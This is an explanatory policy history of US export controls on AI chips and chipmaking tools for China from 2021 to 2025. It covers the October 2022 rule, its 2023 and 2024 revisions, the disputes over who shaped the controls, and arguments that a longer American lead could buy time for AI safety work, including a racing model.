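The NSC staff replied that Beijing had already decided to replace American technology, so continued sales would only help its army and hackers build better AI in the meantime. Chhabra still held this view in September 2025, when he said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that dependence on the United States had looked risky to China ever since Trump's measures against the telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE. He described a pattern in which China buys a technology until it can make it, then pushes out the foreign supplier. But if American restrictions started China's drive for self-reliance, the Treasury was right about how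 China responds to them, and the remaining disagreement was whether restraint in 2021 could still have slowed that drive.

The NSC's answer to the Treasury also depended on the ban on tools, because without it a ban on foreign chips would leave the market to Chinese factories. CSET and the AI commission had argued in detail that China lacked the expertise to build the tools itself. Chivvis and Hsia cite that research in reply to the Treasury's case. They don't report who used it in which meeting, but it is hard to see how the NSC could have made its argument without that or similar research.

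Accounts of the industry's role are less consistent. An NSC official told Chivvis and Hsia that firms such as Nvidia ran a "scorched-earth campaign" against the restrictions, and Chivvis and Hsia write that lobbying delayed the decision. Yet officials had worked in secret, and the 2022 controls caught Nvidia off guard, according to The Wire China. Some of the lobbying that officials remember may date from later revisions of the controls. Chivvis and Hsia also describe toolmakers as generally more supportive than chipmakers, whereas The Wire China reported that the toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research flooded Congress and federal agencies with letters of complaint.

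Biden sided with the NSC. Former officials told Chivvis and Hsia that he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. He wanted narrow measures, and told his staff to use a scalpel. The Wire China dates his approval to early 2022, but Chivvis and Hsia give no date and describe months of high-level argument before the rule came out. Perhaps Biden approved the policy early and the agencies then fought over its limits. Buchanan, who would have gone further, thought it fair that officials had to fight for a measure that would cut China off from such an important technology.

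### August 2022

By summer 2022 the NSC had two reasons to act without waiting for Japan and the Netherlands. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with the two allies about matching controls on chipmaking tools were also moving slowly, so there was less to gain from delay.

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on August 2. China fired missiles into the waters around the island and sent more than a dozen warships into and around the Taiwan Strait. In the week after she left, it flew almost two hundred aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response to the exercises, but that steps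 already well under way became more urgent.

On August 26 the government privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The news became public on September 1. This partial disclosure, which also involved the chip designer AMD, caused weeks of confusion and criticism, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. The full rule followed on October 7. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that month that Washington had the rule ready and was willing to go first to show its allies that it would bear some of the cost.

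Pelosi's visit may explain why the argument inside the government ended when it did, because officials delayed by the Treasury's objections could now point to missiles landing near Taiwan. The visit cannot explain the policy itself, since the strategy paper was a year old by then and the first plan more than seven months old.

### Powerful AI and the Chinese military

Officials had a military reason to restrict chips, since China's armed forces were using American ones in weapons research. Some officials also expected very capable AI to give great power to whichever country built it first. People often call the most ambitious form of such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Both the military concern and the expectation about AI were about China getting ahead. Safety researchers also worry that developers anywhere could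 lose control of such systems or release them without enough care, and a government can want to win a race to AGI without giving this risk much thought.

The Commerce Department publicly justified the rule mainly on military grounds. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst, raised this with Buchanan at a December 2024 event, published as CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Allen said procurement records showed American graphics processors in China's nuclear weapons programme. He added that officials must give the reasons the law requires but need not list every reason they had, and asked whether they had also been thinking about more general and capable AI models. Buchanan, who was still in office, said he had long been convinced that computing power was important for such models. He would not speak for his colleagues, and thought the military facts were "kind of all you need".

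Chhabra was more open after he left government. He told ChinaTalk that the development of language models had been a big focus in 2022, but that nuclear modelling and weapons design were easier for people to understand. He added that those uses did not need enough chips for export controls to really affect them. This is the best evidence that the official justification left out an important part of the reasoning. But Chhabra was speaking three years later, after language models had become famous, and by then he was in charge of national security policy at Anthropic, which builds them and argues for export controls.

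The evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a motive is weaker. Chivvis and Hsia write that Biden officials saw technology restrictions as essential to winning the race to AGI. They cite interviews for most of their claims about the officials' thinking, but their note for this one gives the title of a White House statement on Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping and links to an article on AGI by the consulting firm McKinsey. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions" and made sense for other reasons. In an interview excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that the administration was laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office, but he was talking about AI policy in general.

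No official in these interviews says that the controls were meant to make AI safer. When ChinaTalk's host asked how much unlikely, science-fiction outcomes had figured in policymaking, Chhabra talked about software engineering and cyberattacks. Buchanan described the controls as a way of buying time, but he wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use that time to adopt AI. He took safety seriously later in the administration, when he worked on its AI executive order and defended voluntary testing of new models, but he did not connect that work to the chip controls. Some of the group may still have had safety in mind. Matheny had spent part of his career studying threats to human survival. Chivvis and Hsia do not list him, Khan or Buchanan among the people they thank, so their account may be weak evidence of what those three thought.

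### The argument in Jacobin

Jacob Davis argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin that the safety community was behind the controls. His *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) claimed that public documents showed longtermists were key players in Biden's decision. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and they often conclude that the world must avoid a catastrophe from AI. His *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) went further, saying the controls gave every sign that CSET had carefully directed them.

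Davis based his case on careers and similarities between texts. Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, urged Congress in September 2020 to back allied controls on chipmaking tools, and then taken a White House post in which he would naturally have advised on such controls. Khan made the same argument to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the NSC in April. Davis also quoted the rule's background section, which warned that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. He thought the section could have come straight out of a CSET paper.

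The careers are publicly documented, and officials have since confirmed much of what Davis inferred from them. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a small group, including himself, Chhabra, McGuire and Khan, started the process in 2021, and that many of them had developed the theory in publications in 2019 and 2020. He also recalled Matheny asking how many other opportunities like this they could find. Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the AI commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

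The similar wording is weaker evidence. Any national security official might write a passage about nuclear weapons and missiles, and this one shows no concern for the distant future. The rule also goes beyond CSET's advice by banning the sale of advanced chips to China as a whole. Davis included Kevin Wolf among the advocates he linked to CSET, but Wolf had joined it only in February 2022. Schneider and Zhang (2022), in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, introduce him as a trade lawyer and former official of the Bureau of Industry and Security with thirty years' experience, which would be enough to explain his interest in export controls. "Directed by CSET" is also a stronger claim than Davis's evidence supports. Former CSET staff worked on the policy as government officials, and they needed Sullivan, the Pentagon and finally the president to agree.

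Readers discussed the 2023 article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many longtermists write. One agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and shared Davis's concern about rising tension with China, but thought he had exaggerated the damage to supply chains. This reader also objected to Davis treating Eric Schmidt, the AI commission's chair, as a longtermist. Schmidt seemed to regard AI much like the atomic bomb, as a dangerous weapon that America should build before its rivals. Another reader suspected the movement of disowning people once their work began to look harmful, and argued that if fear of AI leads influential people to do damage, the movement that spread the fear should take some of the blame. Others answered that someone can fear AI without being a longtermist.

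None of these readers claimed to have witnessed the decision, although one said that parts of Davis's story matched what they had heard. Much of the exchange was about who deserves the label, which matters for assigning blame but cannot show whether the officials would have acted differently if they had not cared about catastrophic risk.

### What might have happened anyway

Washington had been tightening controls on Chinese technology firms for years. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the Commerce Department had put ZTE and Huawei on the Entity List, though it later removed ZTE, and had extended the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories. Sullivan credited Trump's officials with starting the technology restrictions, and said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that Biden's team had built them into a full strategy. McGuire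 told The Wire China that he and others outside the administration had realised that the United States held a chokepoint, and that Trump's officials had shown that it had the legal tools to use it.

The Pentagon, for its part, feared that China's forces were catching up, and the existing rules against selling to military users were not keeping chips away from them. According to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, American companies obeyed those rules, but networks of resellers inside China reliably got the chips to the military. If sellers cannot tell which buyers supply the army, a ban on sales to the whole country is the obvious next step, whether or not one has a view about AGI or AI safety.

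Almost any administration in those years would probably have restricted chipmaking tools further. The ban on advanced AI chips is harder to explain without Chhabra's group. The Treasury and Commerce opposed going so far, the military used only a small share of the chips, and most people in government had no particular reason in 2022 to think that computing power would decide who led in AI. Officials less sure that it would might have added more Chinese firms to the Entity List and waited, at least until ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. People close to the safety community had come to believe in scaling unusually early, and this is the most plausible way that community affected the decision. But a defence planner who had read the same papers could have recommended the same ban without ever worrying about an AI system escaping human control.

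## The rule of October 7, 2022 and its revisions

The October 2022 controls cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and from American tools, parts and services for making advanced chips of its own. The US government justified them by citing China's military use of computing and its surveillance of its citizens. The limit on chips was easy to design around, and within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese buyers a legal substitute. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. Much of the part on chipmaking tools resembled proposals by CSET researchers, but the ban on AI chips went against their advice. Critics argued that Washington had acted too early and given up China's dependence on American technology. Supporters replied that China was already trying to end that dependence.

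### What needed a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the controls without first publishing a draft and took comments afterwards. The limits on tools took effect on October 7, those on work by Americans on October 12, and those on chips and supercomputers on October 21. The bureau estimated in the full text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that it would receive 1,700 more licence applications a year, nearly all for chips and computers.

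The rule added powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to the Commerce Control List. Anyone sending them to China needed a licence, whoever the buyer was, and the bureau would normally refuse it. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to chips made abroad with American technology. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security and Kevin Wolf, the former export control official, pointed out in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) that every chip factory uses some American equipment, so every such chip in the world now came under US law.

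Less powerful chips also needed a licence if the seller knew they were for a supercomputer in China. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a hall 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling. By Nvidia's figures, roughly 5,100 A100 chips would reach the 64-bit threshold.

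Another provision restricted sales of foreign-made goods to 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List. They included the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, and the National University of Defense Technology, whose Tianhe supercomputers US officials linked to work on nuclear explosives.

For chipmaking, the limits depended on what a Chinese factory produced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives three thresholds:

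- logic chips, which do calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if their transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat
- DRAM chips, which hold the data a computer is working on, at 18 nanometres or below, measured as half the spacing between repeated features
- NAND flash chips, which keep data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers of memory cells

A seller who knew that a factory made such chips needed a licence to supply it with anything covered by US export law, however ordinary. The bureau would refuse by default if the factory was Chinese-owned, and would decide case by case if it belonged to a company from the United States or a friendly country. The bureau also put certain tools on the Control List, so sellers needed a licence to supply them to any buyer in China. According to Rasser and Wolf, these were American machines for making advanced logic chips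 that had no foreign equivalent at the time. Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking tools could no longer freely buy American parts for them.

The rule restricted people as well as goods. American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to deliver or service equipment for advanced Chinese factories, even when the equipment was foreign and otherwise outside US export law. The bureau based this provision on its powers to control support for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that military-civil fusion made it hard to tell which chips would end up in missile or nuclear programmes. Rasser and Wolf expected the provision to do disproportionate damage, because many of the engineers and executives behind China's progress held American passports or green cards. Shortly after the announcement, ASML and the Chinese toolmaker Naura took such staff off the affected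 work, which Japanese and Dutch engineers could still do.

### Military reasons and four chokepoints

The bureau's official reasons concerned China's armed forces and police. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also said China was using AI to watch its citizens. The bureau noted China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wanted to limit its ability to develop AI for uses that threatened American interests. It did not cite accidents or a loss of control over AI systems as reasons.

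The United States had for decades banned the export to China of chips designed for weapons and of any goods the seller knew were for a weapons programme. The new rule covered unmodified commercial products. According to Rasser and Wolf, the reasoning was that China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers was itself a security risk, whatever any particular buyer meant to do with them.

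The bureau called its measures "targeted". CSIS analyst Gregory Allen thought they were aimed at a limited set of industries but meant to destroy large parts of those industries, which he called "strangling with an intent to kill". He identified four chokepoints in the rule: AI chips, the software for designing them, the tools for making them, and the components of those tools.

Allen explains why the government restricted all four together. When news of the ban on Nvidia's chips came out in September 2022, critics said it would help China's chip designers. Those firms needed more customers to match Nvidia, but could not win them until their chips were as good. Allen cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China. Most AI developers also already used CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and would find it hard to replace. A ban on Nvidia's chips would give its Chinese rivals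 the customers they lacked.

Allen thought this reasoning was sound but that the rest of the rule addressed it. Chinese designers could no longer have advanced AI chips made abroad, because a foreign factory that accepted the order would risk losing its American equipment. The software control worked mainly the same way. A designer might pirate an American program, but no factory outside China could legally make the resulting chip. Chinese factories could not buy the tools to make it, and China could not buy the American components needed to build those tools itself.

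He also saw gaps in the controls. Chinese companies could still buy the chips for data centres outside China, for example in India, and might then smuggle some into China. Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, was missing from the Entity List. Chinese factories had also prepared for a possible ban by buying far more equipment than they needed.

### The A100 and the A800

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export an AI chip to China if the chip had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. This puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second and one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations both score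 4,800. The data speed is the total in both directions over all the chip's connections except those to its working memory.

The A100 data sheet from Nvidia (2021) lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, about 4% over the limit. It also lists double that rate for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but only the ordinary rate counted under the rule. The A100's main links (NVLink) carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and its standard connection to the rest of the server adds another 64 gigabytes a second.

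Nvidia's substitute for the A100, the A800, had the same processor but slower links to other GPUs. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for Lenovo server sellers, describes the NVLink speed as the only difference between the two chips.

| | October 2022 limit | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | – | 312 trillion | 312 trillion |
| Performance score | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
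| NVLink speed, gigabytes per second | – | 600 | 400 |
| Total link speed, gigabytes per second | 600 | 664 | 464 |
| Licence needed for China | Both limits reached | Yes | No |

Nvidia confirmed on November 7, 2022 that it was selling the A800 in China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The company said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that could be reprogrammed to reach it. Nvidia had a strong reason to hurry, since it had warned that the restrictions could affect about $400 million of sales in one quarter.

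Allen explained that officials had included link speed to try to spare powerful chips for single machines, such as games consoles, and restrict those meant to work together in data centres. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave them idle. An analyst told Reuters that the A800 was clearly worse for this purpose. But a chip spends only part of its time exchanging data. If the exchange takes 20% of a training run on the A100, links a third slower would make it take 50% longer and the whole run 10% longer. A Chinese company could make up such a loss by buying more chips.

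### The revisions of October 2023 and December 2024

The A800 stayed on sale for almost a year. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, so a chip with the A100's processing power needed a licence regardless of its link speed. Fortune (2023) presented the change as an attempt to stop Nvidia's profitable trade in relabelled chips. Lenovo had withdrawn its A800 products by October 26. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to fall just below a limit and the chip could still do AI work, she would restrict it the next day.

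CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes the change to two mistakes officials made in the 2022 rule. They underestimated how far developers could get with many weaker chips and relied too much on link speed, which was easy to adjust. CSIS also says companies could have sold chips with "configurable" links, but the 2022 rule already covered those chips if a user could raise the link speed to 600 GB/s.

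The 2023 revision relied on total processing performance, the same score as before, and on performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area. Without the density measure, a company could avoid the limit on total performance by cutting a powerful design into smaller pieces. For example, a hypothetical chip with a score of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If its maker divides it into four, each piece scores only 1,200, well under a limit of 4,800, but its density is still 6. A buyer could connect the four pieces and recover most of the original performance. The revision also distinguished chips designed for data centres from others. It extended the controls to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, to make it harder to send chips to China indirectly.

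Nvidia then offered China a weaker chip, the H20. It complied with the 2023 revision because Nvidia had cut its processing power to less than half that of the A100 while keeping the chip large, so its processing power per unit of area was also low. The revision had dropped the limit on link speed and set none on high-bandwidth memory, and the H20 had faster links and more of this memory than the A100.

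Memory speed can matter more than processing power. The A100's memory delivers about 2 trillion bytes a second, or 1 trillion 16-bit numbers, while its processor can perform 312 trillion operations on such numbers in the same time. To stay busy, the processor must use each number about 300 times before fetching another. Training often allows this, but when a model writes an answer for one user, the processor may use each number only once or twice, in which case it spends most of its time waiting for data. A chip like the H20, with a modest processor and fast memory, can therefore be very good at running trained models.

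In December 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory from the HBM2E generation onwards. This memory was a promising target for controls because, CSIS reports, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supplied the whole market in 2023, Chinese firms had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors still used Samsung's memory. The ban made it harder for Chinese companies to build complete AI chips, but it did not stop sales of the H20, which came with its memory already attached.

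Officials also had to deal with Chinese progress in manufacturing. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines. SMIC used older DUV machines with multi-patterning, which splits a pattern too fine for them into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. The Dutch government had agreed in March 2023 to restrict the most advanced DUV machines, but SMIC already owned suitable equipment. The December 2024 revision extended the controls to tools that factories use for both old and advanced chips, particularly tools suited to multi-patterning.

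American toolmakers had been free to supply advanced Chinese factories from plants in other countries, as long as no Americans took part. The revision ended this by extending the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. One provision applied US law to foreign equipment that contained even a single American chip. The department also added 140 companies to the Entity List, including chip factories with suspected links to Huawei.

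Restrictions on particular factories were hard to enforce, as one SMIC site shows. SMIC had an advanced factory there, which could not buy restricted tools, next to an older one that could. An overhead track carried wafers between them, so they worked as a single plant. The department responded by telling sellers to treat any physical connection to an advanced factory as a warning sign. These were the last major changes before more rules came in January 2025.

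### What the rule took from the research

The 2022 rule most closely resembled the CSET papers on chipmaking tools. Khan had favoured a cut-off of 28 or 16 nanometres in January 2021, the AI commission had chosen 16 two months later, and the rule used 16 or 14. As Khan had advised, the rule withheld many kinds of tool at once and placed limits on supercomputing centres and companies with military links. It also covered everything sent to an advanced factory, which avoided the loophole he had found in SMIC's Entity List restrictions.

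For AI chips, the rule went against Khan and Flynn's advice to keep supplying China's commercial buyers. No one in China could expect a licence for the best AI chips, not even an American company with a data centre there. But the restricted chips were a small part of the market, and Chinese firms could still import most kinds of chip, so the government largely kept to Khan and Flynn's strategy for ordinary chips.

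The government also acted without the allies on whom their plan depended. According to Rasser and Wolf, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together supplied 90% of the tools for advanced chips. They thought that Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM International could produce substitutes for the restricted American machines within months, so without matching controls, Chinese factories might have replacements as early as 2023. Khan had wanted Washington to share the cost of a joint ban with its allies, but the United States initially bore the cost alone and hoped that they would follow.

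The rule mostly left out Khan's proposals for tracking who bought AI chips or rented computing power. As Rasser and Wolf noted, a Chinese developer could still legally rent computing power abroad unless the provider knew it was for weapons of mass destruction. The rule also included nothing like Khan's idea of cutting off anyone who developed AI unsafely.

### From a fixed gap to the largest possible lead

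Three weeks before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead over China. *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), by the law firm Covington, dates his speech to September 16 and treats it as a preview of the rule. The earlier policy of staying a couple of generations ahead had let exporters sell China better products as American ones improved, so the gap stayed about the same.

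Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years and each doubling is a generation. Under the old policy, China could always buy chips with a quarter of the best performance. If the limit stays where it was in 2022, the best chip China can buy has a quarter of the leading performance in 2026 and a sixteenth in 2030. Allen reported that the administration meant to hold its limits constant for this reason. Such a limit doesn't affect chips that China makes itself, so the policy also needed the controls on chipmaking tools.

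Rasser and Wolf described the main aim of the chipmaking measures as freezing China's factories at their current level, but Allen thought the government wanted to push them below it. Some of the measures threatened existing production. SMIC already had a 14-nanometre production line, which might have to slow down or close without American parts and repairs.

Officials tightened the chip limits in 2023 after seeing what Nvidia could still sell. The 2024 memory ban was closer to Sullivan's idea. CSIS expected the ban to keep China at least two generations behind, which resembles the old policy, but a fixed limit at HBM2E would let the gap grow as foreign memory improved.

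### The dispute over timing

Some critics thought that the chip ban would weaken America's position in the long run. As Rasser and Wolf summarised their case, the computing power needed for the largest training runs was doubling about every ten months. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in five years, so a threat to withhold chips might be far more effective in 2027 than in 2022. These critics also shared the Treasury's fear that a ban would speed up China's drive for self-reliance.

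Rasser and Wolf doubted that anyone could predict how much leverage the United States would have later, because China was hiding more of its progress and the cost of computing gave researchers everywhere a reason to find methods that needed less of it. The second reason also counts against the controls, since a ban on chips is less effective if developers can manage with fewer of them.

Their other answer was that China was already seeking self-reliance. In 2015 Beijing had set targets for domestic chip production, and it was spending heavily to meet them. Rasser and Wolf accepted that the controls would make China more determined. But China had missed its targets by a wide margin, and they did not think money alone could make up for the skills and components it lacked. Allen rejected the charge that Washington was wasting its power over the supply chain. He thought it was using some of that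 power to preserve the rest, since China would otherwise catch up.

The reply is more convincing for chipmaking tools than for AI chips. Tools last for many years, and engineers learn by using them, so every year of sales would have left China better able to do without American suppliers. AI chips go out of date much faster. If computing needs really grew 64-fold in five years, the chips that China bought in 2022 would be little use for the largest training runs of 2027, and selling them for a while longer might have done the United States less harm. Seven years of official self-reliance targets had also done little to change what Chinese AI companies bought. Most still chose Nvidia, and the ban gave them a reason to try Chinese chips.

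## The argument that a longer lead buys time for safety

Some safety strategists supported chip controls because a longer lead over China would let American AI developers slow down without being overtaken. Few people made this argument in public when the October 2022 controls came out, but it became prominent later, partly through Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its main weakness is that the controls hold back only Chinese developers, while an American laboratory's closest rivals are usually other American laboratories.

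### What a lead can pay for

The argument has four steps. Export controls slow China's AI developers by limiting their computing power. This lengthens the American lead, which is measured in months. American developers can then use some of those months for safety work and still stay ahead. They are also more likely to do this than Chinese developers would be if China were ahead.

Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and pauses for three months to study a fault. If the rival keeps working at full speed, the lead falls to three months, and a second pause of the same length would eliminate it. With a twelve-month lead, the laboratory could take three such pauses and still be three months ahead.

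A longer lead also leaves more room for error, since no laboratory knows exactly how far ahead it is. If a laboratory believes it is six months ahead but is only two months ahead, a pause of more than two months would put it behind.

| Lead after a three-month pause | Starting six months ahead | Starting twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Rival works at full speed | 3 months | 9 months |
| Rival makes only two months' progress during the pause | 4 months | 10 months |
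| Rival works at full speed, but the true lead was four months shorter | 1 month behind | 5 months |

Chinese developers might well make less progress during an American pause, because they learn from American developers. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers what would happen if American laboratories kept building models but held each one back for an extra six months of tests. Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to copy, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change.

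Cutting the computing power of American laboratories would shorten the lead more. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone would put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down would use up part of the lead but probably not all.

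Extra time helps only if researchers have something useful to do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about how dangerous systems would behave. By 2026 he thought that had changed, and that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the October 2022 controls could not have provided much useful time at first. They would help only if the lead they produced lasted until researchers could use it.

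### Few early supporters

In the weeks after the announcement, people worried about AI risk discussed the controls online, and one of them gave three reasons the controls might reduce that risk. The first was that American developers were more likely to make advanced AI safe, because some influential Americans took the problem seriously and almost nobody in China did. The second was that slowing China would help Americans build advanced AI first, or leave more time for safety research to spread to China. The third was that a chip ban could slow China by a few years because the supply chain had many chokepoints.

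The same person soon withdrew part of the first reason after learning that some Chinese groups worked on AI safety, and accepted that bad relations between the two countries might make those groups' work harder. They also shared other critics' worry that the United States was using up its influence over China too early. Another participant leaned towards seeing the controls as good for safety but thought it was too soon to tell, and expected them to have serious downsides, perhaps even making a war over Taiwan more likely.

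In December 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, compared AI development to a race through a minefield, in which each developer wants to be ahead but one careless step could harm everyone. In April 2023 his colleague Luke Muehlhauser published a list of tentative policy ideas, which included tracking advanced chips and restricting exports of the most powerful AI models to any country. Neither defended the ban on selling chips to China in these texts.

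The early record is thin, mostly quick, hesitant comments by people reacting to a decision others had already made. Some strategists may have been more enthusiastic in private, but there is little public evidence that the safety community campaigned for the controls as a way to buy time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a two-year lead would let the United States give up some of its advantage to get safety right, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin. This was part of a larger case for beating China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Aschenbrenner believed the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build computing infrastructure and energy capacity. A programme on that scale would greatly speed up American AI development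 before anyone slowed it down.

### Amodei's changing case

In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. According to Transformer, he recommended an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND, the research organisation Matheny ran. A group of allied countries would build AI quickly and keep the most important chips from their rivals. They would use their lead mainly as bargaining power, offering authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a stronger, AI-equipped military alliance.

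In a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, Amodei (2025) argued that the new administration could establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and reportedly cost much less to train. Many people took this as proof that the export controls had failed, but Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they mattered more than ever.

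He replied that when a new method halves the cost of reaching a given level of performance, developers spend as much as before, or more, and train a better model. American and Chinese laboratories can both use the new method, so whoever has more chips still has the advantage.

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. He thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting the chips. Smugglers might be able to hide a billion dollars' worth, but hiding a hundred billion dollars' worth would be much harder.

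This reasoning does not require the United States to slow down. Amodei suggested that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can eventually help build smarter AI systems. A country that hopes for this has a reason to move faster while it is ahead.

The next month, ChinaTalk's interviewer asked Amodei how his support for controls fitted with the safety community's old warnings about racing. He said the two "aren't really opposed". He was still concerned about a race, and worried about the United States and China being equally matched. This is closer to the safety argument, because neither of two equal rivals can stop without falling behind.

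Other defenders of the controls argued only from national security. Tarun Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the biggest controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Chhabra (2025) also said that the Biden administration, where he had led much of the work on the controls, had not acted decisively or quickly enough. Anthropic has argued that prompt action could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead would also help in safety talks with Chinese experts.

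People can support the controls without being enthusiastic about a contest with China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and its risks, reviewed another of Amodei's essays in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought an aggressively adversarial attitude was unlikely to lead to good outcomes, and he objected that Amodei was still committed to racing.

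The November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had a tenfold advantage in computing power, worth a lead of one or two years. It argued that safety measures would cost too little to threaten this lead. If so, American developers could already do most of the safety work being asked of them without losing their lead, and a longer one would add little. The case for tighter controls is stronger if safety would require long pauses or large cuts in computing power.

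### The size of the gap and the fear of losing

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an AI race. It helps show how controls on China could make AI development safer or more dangerous.

Several teams compete to build advanced AI first. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone.

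Every team values a disaster at 0 and its own safe victory at 1. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus a number called enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by choosing one below 0.2. It would then have at most a 20% chance of a safe victory, for an expected payoff of at most 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which also gives an expected payoff of 0.2. The follower therefore gains nothing by taking the risk.

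If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower would race, because winning with a safety level just below 0.3 would be worth almost 0.3 to it, whereas letting the leader win would be worth only 0.25. The highest safety level the leader can choose without prompting the follower to race is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| | Capability gap | Enmity | Highest safety level the leader can afford | Chance of disaster at that level |
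|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls widen the gap | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Enmity grows by the same proportion | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
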